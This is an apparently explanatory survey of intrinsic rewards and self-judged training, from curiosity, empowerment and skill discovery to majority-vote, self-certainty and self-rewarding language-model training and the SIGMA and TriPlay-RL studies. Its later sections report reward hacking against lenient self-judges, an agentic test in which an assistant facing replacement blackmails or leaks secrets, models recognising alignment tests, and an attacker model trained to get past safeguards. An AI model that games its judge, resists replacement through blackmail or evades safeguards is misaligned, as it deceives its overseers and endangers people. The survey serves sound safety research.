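$L_{\text{before}}$ and $L_{\text{after}}$ are the lengths of the description before and after the learner improves its compression method. Suppose the robot's record takes up 10,000 bits. If the robot discovers that boxes slide in the direction of a push, and this shortens the description to 9,400 bits, its reward is 600. A dark room gives no reward because its description is already as short as it can be, and a screen of random noise gives none because its description can never be shortened. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) presented a related system called Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity. In the simplest versions of learning progress, the reward is the old prediction error minus the new one.

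Progress is harder to measure than error, because measuring it requires comparing the model with an earlier version of itself on the same kind of event. In 2017, Pathak and colleagues wrote that nobody knew a computationally feasible way to do this. That has changed, at least in small tests. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes a learning-progress method that gives about the same reward for predictable and random changes between images of handwritten digits, and both rewards fall to zero after about 150 steps. An earlier method designed to withstand noise needed about 400 steps, and until then its rewards would have drawn an agent towards the random changes. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) proposes another computationally feasible method, based on cumulative improvement in prediction error.

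### Empowerment

Empowerment is a reward for control. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, define it as the largest amount of information that an agent's next $n$ actions could carry about themselves into its sensors:

$$\mathcal{E}_t=\max_{p(a_t^n)} I(A_t^n;S_{t+n})$$

$A_t^n$ is the sequence of $n$ actions starting at time $t$, and $S_{t+n}$ is the sensor reading after the last of them. The mutual information $I$ measures, in bits, how much someone could learn about the actions from that reading alone. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions, so empowerment depends on what the agent could do rather than what it does. If a robot can reliably reach any of $N$ distinguishable states, its empowerment is $\log_2 N$ bits, as *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) explains. A robot that can reach four corners has an empowerment of 2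 bits, and one whose motors have failed has an empowerment of zero.

A television that shows a random picture when the robot presses a button adds very little to the robot's empowerment, because the robot cannot choose which picture appears. The robot may be able to tell from the picture that it pressed the button, but that adds at most one bit. Effects that the robot cannot sense add nothing, so disturbing people in the next room does not count if the robot neither sees nor hears them.

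In a later introduction, also called *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) contrast this reward with curiosity. A curious learner looks for things it doesn't know, while an empowered one can stay where it is if it has many options there. Their example is a corkscrew, which most people would rather own even with no bottle to open. They equate death with zero empowerment, so this reward gives an agent a reason to stay alive, which prediction error doesn't. But an agent can only act on that reason if it already has a model of what its actions do. A robot that has never seen stairs would have to explore them, or be given a model, before it could calculate that a fall would leave it with no options.

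### Skills that a network can tell apart

Each reward described so far trains one policy, but a general-purpose robot needs a range of skills. *Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) introduced DIAYN, a method that learns many skills at once by rewarding differences between them.

At the start of each episode, the program draws a skill code $z$ at random, say a number from 1 to 4. The policy receives this number along with its observations, so the same network can behave differently for each code. A second network, the discriminator, sees each state the robot gets into, but not the code or the actions, and estimates which code the program drew. The reward at each step is

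$$r=\log q(z\mid s)-\log p(z)$$

where $q(z\mid s)$ is the probability that the discriminator assigns to the correct code in state $s$, and $p(z)$ is the probability of drawing that code. The logarithm is the natural one.

With four equally likely skills, $p(z)$ is 0.25. If the robot is running skill 3 and the discriminator gives that skill a probability of 0.9, the reward is $\log 0.9-\log 0.25$, or about 1.28. If the discriminator can't tell the skills apart, it gives 0.25 and the reward is 0. If it gives 0.1 because the state is more typical of another skill, the reward is about −0.92. The maximum is $\log 4$, about 1.39. Training is cooperative because the policy and the discriminator both do better when each skill leads to recognisable states. The average reward is a lower bound on the mutual information between skills and states.

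DIAYN also rewards randomness in the robot's actions. A skill that acts randomly near the states another skill visits will sometimes enter them and lose reward, so the skills tend to spread out. Eysenbach and colleagues proved that in a simple grid world, without the randomness bonus, dividing the cells evenly between the skills is optimal.

The term $-\log p(z)$ is the same number whatever the robot does, but it makes the reward positive in any state where the discriminator does better than chance, which gives the robot a reason to keep going. Without the term, the reward could never be above zero, and a robot that loses a little at every step would do best to end the episode as soon as possible. Eysenbach and colleagues note that designers can drop the term for tasks where ending early is desirable, so a person still decides whether survival counts as good.

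### Rewarding distance as well as difference

A discriminator can identify skills from very small differences. Four skills that stand still with one leg at slightly different angles can each earn the full reward of 1.39 at every step, so the agent has no incentive to walk. This happens because stretching or shrinking the differences between states does not change the mutual information.

*Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2022), known as LSD, addresses this by treating each skill as a direction in which to travel. A network $\phi$ turns every state into a point in a space with as many dimensions as the skill code, and the reward for moving from state $s$ to $s'$ is

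$$r=(\phi(s')-\phi(s))^{\top}z\quad\text{where}\quad \lVert\phi(x)-\phi(y)\rVert\le d(x,y)$$

for all states $x$ and $y$. The reward is high when the robot moves a long way in the direction $z$. If $z$ is $(1,0)$ and the robot goes from $(0,0)$ to $(3,1)$, it earns 3 in total, whatever route it takes. With $z$ equal to $(-1,0)$, the same journey would cost it 3. The constraint prevents $\phi$ from turning a tiny movement into a huge one. In LSD, $d$ is the ordinary straight-line distance between states, so the only way to earn more is to change the state more.

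Straight-line distance treats all parts of the state alike. In *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2023) examined a simulated robot arm with an object in front of it. Both LSD and DIAYN learned to move the gripper but not the object. Waving the gripper changes the state as much as pushing the object does, and it is much easier. Their method, CSD, makes $d$ larger for changes that are rare under the current skills. It trains a second model to predict the next state, then measures how far the actual state is from the prediction, relative to the usual spread. Suppose the gripper's next position usually varies by 1 centimetre around its predicted position and the object's by 0.1. A deviation of 1 centimetre then counts as 1 for the gripper and 100 for the object, because the ratio is squared. As the robot gets better at moving the object, the object's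 movements become less unusual and count for less. CSD learned to manipulate the object without being told which part of the state represented it.

*METRA* (2023) measures the distance between two states by how many steps it takes to get from one to the other. It limits how far $\phi$ can move in a single step, so $\phi$ can place two states far apart only if they are many steps apart. This works directly from camera images, where the straight-line distance between two sets of pixels means little. Learners trained with *METRA* reach a much wider range of states than those trained with the earlier methods.

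### What each reward pays for a broken vase

If the four-legged robot in the earlier example is rewarded for prediction error, its first collision with the vase earns a large reward, because the forward model predicts such an unfamiliar event badly. The reward may not fade quickly afterwards. Shards land differently every time, so if the encoder represents them, the result of breaking things stays hard to predict, like a noisy television that the robot controls. In a simulator that replaces the vase after each episode, the robot could go on breaking it indefinitely.

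The reward for breaking vases would fade sooner if it were based on learning progress. Once the robot's model has learned that pushed vases fall and break, the random positions of the shards offer nothing more to learn. But one accident may not be enough to learn this, so the robot may earn reward for several breakages first. Schmidhuber acknowledges that his argument assumes curiosity is useful and ignores the possibility that it may be harmful.

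DIAYN neither rewards nor penalizes breaking the vase as such; it rewards any behaviour that makes a skill identifiable. Suppose that skill 3 breaks the vase at the start of each simulated episode while the other three skills leave it alone. The shards then identify skill 3 for the rest of the episode, earning up to 1.39 per step. Standing in a corner that no other skill uses would earn just as much, so whether the vase breaks depends largely on chance early in training. In a real room where nobody replaces the vase, every later episode would begin with shards on the floor, whichever skill was running. The shards would no longer identify a skill, so having broken the vase would no longer earn a reward.

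The distance-based methods that are better at learning to handle objects also put the vase at greater risk. LSD uses straight-line distance, so if the state includes the vase's position, knocking it over and moving it 30 centimetres adds little compared with walking across the room. METRA puts the same limit on the distance of each step, whether or not something breaks, but a robot that travels in every direction will sometimes run into the vase. CSD gives extra credit for changes that the current skills rarely cause, such as knocking over a vase.

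Empowerment is the only one of these rewards that can favour keeping the vase intact. Suppose that within its planning horizon, the robot can reach eight positions and can leave the vase either standing or broken. That makes 16 distinguishable outcomes, or 4 bits. Once the vase is broken, the robot cannot repair it, so only eight outcomes remain, or 3 bits. The intact vase therefore adds one bit, because the robot can still break it. But if the vase blocks a gap and breaking it would put 32 positions within reach, empowerment rises to 5 bits after the break, so the reward favours breaking it. Neither calculation includes the owner's attachment to the vase. Because an agent with more options can also do more damage, Amodei and colleagues considered penalising empowerment instead of rewarding it.

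A reward for prediction error makes the robot's first fall down the stairwell attractive, and the robot learns only afterwards that nothing surprising happens to it once it is broken. Empowerment discourages the fall if the robot's model already includes it. DIAYN may assign one of its four skills to the bottom of the stairs, because that skill is easy to distinguish from the three that keep the robot upstairs. If all four skills led to a fall, the discriminator could no longer tell them apart and none would earn any reward.

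### What unguided learners have done

Eysenbach and colleagues used DIAYN to train simulated robots. A two-legged robot called the half-cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, but also to do flips and fall over. A one-legged hopper learned to balance, hop and dive. A four-legged "ant" learned to jump and to walk along many kinds of curve, though never in a straight line. The reward treats a dive and a hop alike, as long as the discriminator can tell them apart.

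Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models*, measured how often a simulated half-cheetah rolled over when trained with *METRA*. It did so more than half of the time when its input was joint angles and positions, and in over 70 per cent of episodes when it learned from camera images. Rolling is an effective way to travel in a simulator, but it could damage a real robot. LSD rarely flipped in the image-based test, but only because it hardly moved. The unguided methods thus achieved wide coverage only with frequent flips.

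The researchers also marked part of the ground as hazardous, on the right for the cheetah and at the bottom left for a four-legged robot. *METRA* explored the hazardous areas as readily as the rest. The ground there had a different colour but did nothing to the robot, so no learner could have discovered the hazard from its own experience. The experiment therefore shows that an objective based on coverage includes every area that nobody excludes, but not that such a learner would keep returning to a place that damaged it. Yang, Moerland and colleagues averaged three runs for each method. Guided methods such as DoDont and their own FoG are designed to prevent both problems.

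In DIAYN, a designer can restrict what the robot learns by showing the discriminator only part of the state, such as the position of the ant's centre of mass. The robot then gets no reward for skills that differ only in posture, so its skills have to differ in where it goes. With this restriction, the ant did better on a navigation task. A designer could likewise leave the vase out of what the discriminator sees. This would remove the robot's incentive to break the vase, but wouldn't give it a reason to avoid doing so.

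### Invention and control

The designers of these methods don't have to specify the behaviours they get, so they can't know in advance which ones will appear. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) examine this problem in its most ambitious form, open-ended search, in which systems keep inventing as biological evolution does. They see a basic tension between creativity and control.

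Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish what the designer hopes for, what the algorithm rewards and what the resulting agents pursue. In ordinary machine learning, the reward expresses the designer's hope fairly directly. In open-ended search, it is a guess about which conditions will lead to something good. Evolution rewarded survival and reproduction, and human intelligence was one of its many products. People then developed aims of their own, and they use birth control even though evolution rewarded reproduction. For the robot, the designer hopes for a set of useful and harmless skills, but the reward is $\log q(z\mid s)-\log p(z)$, which has no term for usefulness or harm. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer of such a system to the regulator of an economy, who sets incentives but does not choose the products.

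People can sometimes reshape the products of an open-ended process afterwards. Breeders turned wolves into dogs, and an experiment produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage without solving the problem they were meant to solve. The successes came from selecting animals under human supervision over many generations, which is more like letting a learner explore in a simulator. The failures came from releasing animals into an environment that nobody controlled, which is more like letting it explore in an occupied house.

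A more surprising argument is that it can be good for agents' aims to differ from their reward. Love, justice and art matter to people partly because people do not devote themselves to maximising their number of descendants. Much of AI safety research, by contrast, tries to stop a system's aims from drifting away from the ones it was given, and Ecoffet and colleagues conclude that open-ended search may be fundamentally in tension with that approach. The argument offers little reassurance, because it rests on the single case of human evolution, judged by people whose values came from that process. Agents that depart from their original incentives could move towards human values or away from them. Ecoffet and colleagues note that the outlook may depend on whether there are objective moral truths that capable agents would come to recognise, which philosophers dispute.

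One of the paper's research proposals, selective discovery, applies directly to the vase. The problem is whether a search can find desirable behaviours without ever trying catastrophic ones. A simple test would be to find as many new policies as possible without evaluating any that crash into a wall. In a harder version, the search algorithm would receive one list of outcomes to achieve and another to avoid, and might use the relationships between them to stay away from the second list. The algorithm would not need examples of bad behaviour, but someone would still have to write the list of outcomes to avoid. Ecoffet and colleagues offer few firm recommendations because they consider the existing evidence inconclusive.

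*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) builds on their argument and takes a firmer position. It argues that guidance suited to an early stage may stop working as the system changes, so people have to keep updating it. Curiosity shows how this can happen even when the reward formula stays the same. Suppose that breaking the vase earns 3 for surprise and carries a fixed penalty of 2, for a net reward of 1. On the first day, an unexplored box earns 5, so going to the box gives the higher return. A week later, the robot can predict everything about the box, which now earns only 0.1, so breaking the vase is now the best option in the room even though the penalty hasn't changed.

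The paper also claims that open-ended systems have no fixed, explicitly specified objective and that their values emerge from how the system develops. That is too strong for the methods in this section, which all have an objective that fits on one line, but it is truer of what the objective rewards in practice. Under DIAYN, the reward for a behaviour depends on what the other skills are doing, and under CSD, it depends on what the robot already finds easy. A designer can therefore learn little from the formula about which behaviours it will favour a month later.

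### Borrowing a human sense of what is interesting

Formulas for curiosity can also reward learning that is not worthwhile. For example, a robot could make steady progress for years by learning exactly how each box slides over each floorboard. *OMNI* (2023) identifies this as a central obstacle for open-ended learning, because learnable tasks are not necessarily interesting and nobody has managed to write a formula for interestingness. *OMNI* instead uses a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, such as a language model, to choose interesting tasks from those on which the learner can make progress. The paper argues that these models have absorbed human notions of what is interesting from the enormous amount of human writing in their training data.

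*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) extends this to tasks that do not exist yet. A model proposes a new task and writes the code for its environment. The system then retrieves the most similar tasks from its archive, and a model judges whether the new task is interesting compared with them, for example because it is novel, surprising, diverse or worthwhile. The system adds tasks that pass this check to the archive, and later proposals build on them.

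Using a language model to judge tasks brings human judgement back into the training signal, although no person rates a task. The judgement comes from the people who wrote the model's training text and from the designers who chose the model and wrote its instructions. A word such as "worthwhile" in those instructions lets the system reject a task that is new and learnable but pointless, which prediction error and DIAYN cannot do. It could also lead the system to reject smashing vases, if the model treats destruction as not worthwhile. But a task can be interesting without being acceptable. People have written a great deal about accidents, crimes and explosions because they find them interesting, so a model trained on this writing could approve a new way of toppling a vase because it is surprising and unlike anything in the archive.

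## The model as its own judge

OMNI uses a language model to judge whether a task is interesting. A language model can also judge answers, including its own, so training no longer needs a person, a game or a code executor to score each attempt. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) calls a reward intrinsic if it comes only from the model's own outputs, and external if it comes from something independent of the model. A model's assessment of its own work can change at every training step, while a compiler will keep rejecting the same faulty program.

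### Rewarding the most common answer

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on exam questions without using the answer key. The model answers each question 64 times. As in R-Zero, the most common answer counts as correct, so every solution that reaches it earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0.

Majority voting raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024, a hard American mathematics exam, from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent. This gain probably overstates what the method can do. Gupta and Joshi (2026) warn in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that the model may already have been trained on the exam's questions. In one of the studies they cover, even random rewards raised its score on another mathematics test, MATH-500, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama models gained little or nothing from random rewards, so they make a fairer test.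 Majority voting raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 4.6 to 10.0 per cent on AIME 2024 and from 48.6 to 63.7 per cent on MATH-500.

The method can work even when the majority answer is wrong on most questions. On AIME 2024, only 37 per cent of the majority answers were correct at the start of training, but 92 per cent of the rewards were, because the model's mistakes were scattered. Its most common answer made up only 16.6 per cent of its attempts. If 17 per cent of attempts give the same wrong answer, 5 per cent give the right one and the other 78 per cent give various other wrong answers, the majority answer is wrong, but the 78 per cent still correctly receive a reward of 0.

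### When a wrong answer wins the vote

A model can make the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 12, but a common mistake leads to 15. The model answers 15 in 40 per cent of attempts, 12 in 30 per cent, and various other numbers in the rest. In ten typical attempts, the four 15s receive a reward of 1 because 15 is the most common answer, and everything else receives 0, so seven of the ten rewards are wrong. Group Relative Policy Optimization subtracts the average reward of 0.4 and divides by the standard deviation of about 0.49. Each 15 then counts as +1.22 and every other answer as −0.82, so training discourages the correct answer as strongly as the other wrong answers.

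He and colleagues worked out where this leads. Let $p$ be the probability of the majority answer, and let $\beta$ set the penalty for moving away from the current policy. If training fully optimises the reward, the new probability is

$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+(1-p)}$$

The table applies this formula repeatedly, with $\beta$ chosen so that $e^{1/\beta}=2$.

| Round | 15 (wrong, most common) | 12 (correct) | Other answers |
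|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 57% | 21% | 21% |
| 2 | 73% | 14% | 14% |
| 3 | 84% | 8% | 8% |
| 5 | 96% | 2% | 2% |

The average reward equals the share of attempts that give the majority answer, so it rises from 0.40 to 0.96 while accuracy falls from 30 to 2 per cent. Anyone watching only the reward would think training was going well. Real training moves in smaller steps, but He and colleagues proved that the model still ends up always giving the answer that was most common at the start, provided that answer remains the most common and keeps gaining probability. If 15 had been correct, the same process would have made the model almost perfect on this question.

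They call this effect sharpening. They trained a small model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a reward for confidence. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, whether it was right or wrong. But what a model learns from one problem can help with others. When they trained on 32 problems for which nearly all the initial majority answers were wrong, scores on two separate mathematics exams still improved. This may explain how some of Zuo and colleagues' models became much more accurate than their initial majority votes.

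### Confidence and self-assigned verdicts

Voting requires answers that a program can compare, which rules out essays and most advice. *Intuitor*, the method introduced in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), rewards confidence instead. Before writing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The reward, called self-certainty, measures how far these probabilities are from a uniform distribution $U$, averaged over the tokens of the response $y$ to a question $x$:

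$$r(x,y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(U\,\Vert\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 25 per cent each would give a reward of 0, while probabilities of 97, 1, 1 and 1 per cent would give about 2.08. The formula does not use the correct answer, so a wrong answer gets the same reward as an equally confident right one.

Intuitor did as well on mathematics as training with known answers. But in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), self-certainty led to collapse in every setting under prolonged training, and majority voting succeeded only with models specialised in mathematics. The length of training may explain much of the disagreement. Gupta and Joshi describe one study in which self-certainty kept working for 150 steps and others in which it collapsed in longer runs.

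A third approach, often called self-rewarding, is to have the model judge whether a response meets a requirement and use its judgment as the reward. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) explains that when the same network is both judge and learner, the reward can rise because the responses get better or because the judge gets more lenient, and training does not favour the first. Typically, the judge ends up approving almost everything. In the paper's experiment without safeguards, the model's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell by about 19 points in 400 steps and ended well below where it started.

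Self-judgement is more promising where checking is much easier than solving. He and colleagues tried it on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Around step 200, the policy began to exploit the judge. The accuracy of the rewards dropped but then recovered, and the share of puzzles the model actually solved kept rising. They treat this as an external reward because arithmetic determines the right verdict, but the model still had to do the arithmetic. Checking whether an action is harmful can be much harder than checking arithmetic.

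### How long the gains last

He and colleagues also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on about 17,000 mathematics problems with majority voting. At first it did as well as a model trained with the correct answers, but later its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. They tuned five intrinsic rewards extensively, but even the most stable settings only delayed the collapse to around step 1,000, after roughly four passes through the data. One of the rewards multiplied the probabilities of all tokens, which led to very short answers because every extra token lowers the product. Two others, based on average uncertainty, led to repetitive text.

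The model remained stable for 600 steps when trained on 128 problems or fewer, but consistently ended up reward hacking when trained on 512 or more. He and colleagues suggest that a small training set changes the model's behaviour only locally. This would help explain Zuo and colleagues' success, since they trained on individual exams and benchmarks.

Huang and colleagues found that larger models kept improving for more rounds in R-Zero. The 4-billion-parameter model improved until the third round, while the 1.7-billion-parameter model peaked in the second and the 0.6-billion-parameter model in the first. All three stayed above their starting scores even after they declined. R-Zero's filter may contribute to the decline, because it discards questions on which nearly all answers agree, where a majority vote is most likely to be right.

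*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for EasyRL, a method in which a model labels problems for its own further training. By the third round, the average mathematics score had risen from 37.1 to 40.3 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 45.3 to 50.6 for a 7-billion-parameter one. Further rounds brought little improvement or made the models worse, which Yu and colleagues attribute to accumulating label errors. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), which introduced EasyRL, found that label accuracy rose steadily, but it examined only three rounds.

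Improvement doesn't always stop after three rounds. *Dr. Zero* (2026), which trains agents to search for information, found little or no improvement after the second round. *MM-Zero* (2026), which trains models that handle images, still found improvement in the fifth. *RemoteZero* (2026) found that performance levelled off after six rounds of training on geographical images, but improved further with new data. New problems can help a model that has run out of fresh ones, but not one whose labels are getting worse.

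Averages can also hide damage. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of three models in which 21.6 per cent of problems were lost to self-training and only 0.7 per cent were newly learned, although average accuracy stayed level or rose. A modest amount of outside evidence helps a lot. In one experiment they cover, a formal proof check on the majority answer gave an average score of 35.40, compared with 35.56 for training with the correct answers. In another, correct labels for a fifth of the problems prevented collapse, but only when the researchers targeted particular problems instead of choosing at random.

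*Survival is the Only Reward* (2026) argues that any self-training system needs a selection signal from outside. It adds that using a second model as a checker is not enough, because the two models can come to cooperate tacitly. The evidence from mathematics mostly supports the first claim for long training runs. But there is no proof checker for behaviour, so researchers have tried giving the judge written criteria instead.

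### Judges with and without a rubric

A rubric is a list of specific criteria for judging a response. Yu and colleagues tested how much a rubric helps, using 150 examples from an existing collection called RubricBench. Length could mislead the judge in 50 of these, formatting in another 50, and tone in the last 50. Nine models had to identify the better response, first without a rubric and then with one.

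| Judge | Without rubric | With rubric |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.50 | 0.84 |

Without a rubric, most of the judges did no better than random guessing, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse, because the examples were chosen to make superficial features misleading. Its accuracy on formatting alone was 0.28. All nine models improved with a rubric, by an average of 0.18 to 0.39. The sample is small, but the largest gains are far too big to be due to chance.

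But the experiment tested judges on fixed examples, whereas training pushes a policy towards responses that the judge wrongly rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe a weak judge that applied medical rubrics during training. Among the criteria it newly marked as met, the share that the policy had not actually met grew from 39 to 65 per cent. A stronger judge showed no such trend, but judges who did not use the rubric still preferred the untrained model's responses on 78.4 per cent of prompts. A better judge can therefore apply a rubric more accurately without fixing flaws in the rubric itself. Yu and colleagues don't say who wrote their rubric, so their results show that having criteria helps, but not that a model can supply them.

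### From Constitutional AI to SIGMA

Constitutional AI, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2022, applied this idea to harmful behaviour. People wrote a short list of principles, the "constitution". A language model answered prompts, used the principles to criticise and rewrite its answers, and was then trained on the rewritten versions. In a second stage, a model compared pairs of answers according to the principles, and its choices replaced human ratings of harmfulness as the training signal. People still supplied the principles and prompts.

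In *SIGMA*, published in October 2026, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues also had the model write the prompts. They started with Qwen 3.6-27B, which already had extensive training as an assistant, and a written specification of how it should behave. The specification, adapted partly from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models, has three chapters, on being safe, ethical and helpful, divided into eight sections. They also supplied a short list of subject areas and types of misbehaviour.

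From these, the model wrote 935 scenarios and developed them into 7,137 pairs of dilemmas. The two dilemmas in a pair differ in one fact that changes the right behaviour, such as whether someone has authorised an action. For example, an assistant might have to decide whether to delete customer records, with a manager's approval in one version and without it in the other. So the model cannot do well by refusing everything that looks dangerous.

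The model also wrote a rubric for each dilemma, along with one good response and some bad ones. It then checked its own work in three ways:

- The good response had to satisfy the whole rubric, and the bad ones had to fail the relevant parts.
- The rubric and the good response had to agree with the specification.
- At least one fresh attempt at the pair had to fail some part of its rubric, which ruled out dilemmas that were too easy.

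If a check failed, the model revised the dilemma and tried again. The bad responses are negative examples that the model invented, but Zhang and colleagues used them only for these checks, not for training.

They trained two versions. For the first, the model wrote 16 responses to each dilemma with the specification in view. It kept the response with the highest rubric score among those that complied with every section, and training taught it to reproduce that response and the reasoning behind it. The second version used reinforcement learning, with the reward

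$$R=R_{\text{rubric}}\times R_{\text{spec}}$$

where the two factors are the fractions of rubric items and specification sections that the judge considers satisfied. A response that meets three of four rubric items and six of eight sections earns 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56.

Unlike the training dilemmas, the tests required the model to act over many steps and use tools. AgentHarm measures how far a model carries out harmful requests. Agentic Misalignment measures how often an email assistant that is about to be replaced uses blackmail, leaks secrets or takes an action that could kill someone.

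| Measure | Before | First version | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm, harmful tasks (lower is better) | 22.6 | 14.8 | 14.9 |
| AgentHarm, harmless tasks (higher is better) | 76.6 | 76.7 | 76.9 |
| Agentic Misalignment (lower is better) | 79.1 | 3.8 | 9.0 |
| Pursuit of power and similar goals (lower is better) | 56.6 | 19.7 | 28.9 |

Both versions improved without becoming less useful on harmless tasks, and they outperformed a form of Constitutional AI that used the same model and specification. Without the model's checks on its own dilemmas, the reinforcement-learning version's Agentic Misalignment score was worse, at 20.3 instead of 9.0. Some results got worse after training, including the first version's score on a test of graduate-level science, which fell from 85.2 to 82.0. Zhang and colleagues ran only one round, so they didn't test whether the gains would last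 through the repeated rounds that caused trouble in mathematics. They also acknowledge that models sometimes recognise alignment tests, which could make the results look better than the models' behaviour in real use.

### Training an attacker, a defender and an evaluator

*TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, January 2026) adds an opponent that looks for the model's weaknesses, which SIGMA lacks. It trains three copies of a language model in turn. The attacker rewrites harmful requests to get past a model's safeguards, the defender responds, and the evaluator classifies the response. The defender earns −1 for an unsafe response, 0 for a simple refusal and 1 for a response that is both safe and helpful.

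The attacker earns reward for succeeding against several models at once and for keeping the original request's meaning, and loses reward for repeating itself. When Tan and colleagues removed the repetition penalty and the other two roles from training, the attacker settled on a few fixed templates. These worked on one weak model 98 per cent of the time but hardly ever on a stronger one.

After ten rounds, the 14-billion-parameter defender gave in to 4.6 per cent of attacks from JailBreakBench, a standard test, down from 31.5 per cent. Its general reasoning scores barely changed. The attacker also improved, and its success rate against another model, Qwen3-8B, rose from about 22 to 68 per cent over 16 rounds. Such an attacker would also help someone who wanted to misuse other models.

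The largest evaluator ended up sorting 98.2 per cent of test cases correctly into three categories, but the smallest got only 56.2 per cent right. These figures partly measure agreement between models, because the test set relied heavily on automatic labels. The evaluator's training labels came from votes by several separate models rather than its own judgement, which makes TriPlay-RL less self-contained than its three-role design suggests. Tan and colleagues warn that errors in evaluation could still grow over repeated rounds.

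### Whose standard the model applies

The claim that a model can supply its own standard of bad behaviour combines three separate questions, and the methods answer them differently.

| Method | Who set the standard | Who applies it | Does the judge change in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTRL | Designers, who chose agreement | The model, by voting | Yes |
| Intuitor | Designers, who chose confidence | The model | Yes |
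| Soft-SVeRL | People, through the stated requirements | The model | Yes |
| SIGMA, first version | People, through the specification | The starting model | No |
| TriPlay-RL | People, through the three categories and initial requests | A separate evaluator | Yes, using other models' votes |

People set the standard in every case, if only by deciding that agreement or confidence should count as good. SIGMA shows how much this choice matters. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a specification containing only the safety principles, misbehaviour fell furthest, but the score on harmless tasks dropped from 76.6 to 66.8. With only the helpfulness principles, training did not make the model less willing to carry out harmful requests. The model wrote the dilemmas, rubrics and grades each time, but the specification people gave it determined which way its behaviour changed.

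The model contributes most through interpretation. "Broadly ethical" does not settle whether an assistant may delete a particular file, so the model has to decide, using what it learned from human writing and its developers' earlier training. It seems to have had much of this ability already. In a pilot test on simpler prompts, its own judge approved every response the model wrote with the specification in view. Much of SIGMA's effect may therefore come from making the model do by default what it could already do when shown the specification. Zhang and colleagues caution that the method amplifies the model's own interpretation, including any flawed or narrow values in the specification.

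How long the process remains safe may depend on whether the judge changes. In SIGMA's first version, the model graded all the responses before training began, so it could not raise its reward by becoming lenient. That version matched or beat reinforcement learning on all four safety tests, apart from a negligible difference on one combined AgentHarm score. A fixed judge can still make mistakes that a policy can learn to exploit, but its standard doesn't change. If the improved model became the judge for a second round, a small misreading in the first could affect the next set of dilemmas, rubrics and grades.

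Consistency offers little protection against such a misreading. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, concedes that consistent behaviour does not guarantee honesty. It doesn't guarantee good judgement either. Suppose a language model controls the robot in the room and considers ten times whether to push past the vase. If it decides not to seven times, because people's writing has taught it that vases are worth protecting, majority-vote training will make it more careful. But if the vase looks like rubbish and the model decides seven times to push past, the same training will make it more likely to break the vase, even if the owner values it.

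## Who sets the training signal when no one labels the data

A model that judges its own work still applies a standard that people chose. But setting a training signal can mean writing the reward function, supplying its inputs (the facts it scores at each step), or changing it later, and different people or machines can do each. In Christiano and colleagues' backflip experiment, the researchers wrote the formula that turned choices into scores, while the contractors supplied the choices and had no control over the formula. In majority voting, designers decide to reward agreement, and the model's own answers determine which answer is rewarded.

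Suppose the designers of the robot in the room write a penalty for hard contact and then leave for a week. While they are away, a force sensor supplies the penalty's inputs. If the sensor comes loose, the robot can hit anything without losing reward, even though the formula is unchanged. And if the penalty is too small, so that pushing through the vase earns more reward than walking round it, nobody can raise it until the designers return.

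### What people still supply

The table lists what people provided for five systems that learned largely from their own experience. AlphaProof, DeepMind's program for formal mathematics, searches for proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a 2025 language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, learned to write long chains of reasoning through reinforcement learning, without first imitating worked examples.

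| System | Rules or verifier | Tasks | Starting model | Filters | Stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Rules and scoring of Go | One game, always from an empty board | Untrained network | New network had to win over 55% of 400 games | 3 days, or 40 for the larger version |
| AlphaProof | Lean's proof checker | Human-written problems, which a language model translated into Lean | Language model that had seen about 100,000 human proofs | Only proofs that passed the checker counted | Researchers' choice |
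| DIAYN | Formula that rewards distinguishable skills | None, but a simulator and a set number of skills | Untrained networks | Choice of what the discriminator sees | Researchers' choice |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Known answers, tests for code, a required format | Mathematics, coding and other checkable questions | Model pretrained on human text | Only questions that a rule could check | Researchers' choice |
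| Absolute Zero | Code executor | One example program | Model pretrained on human text | Forbidden modules, check for repeatable output | Researchers' choice |

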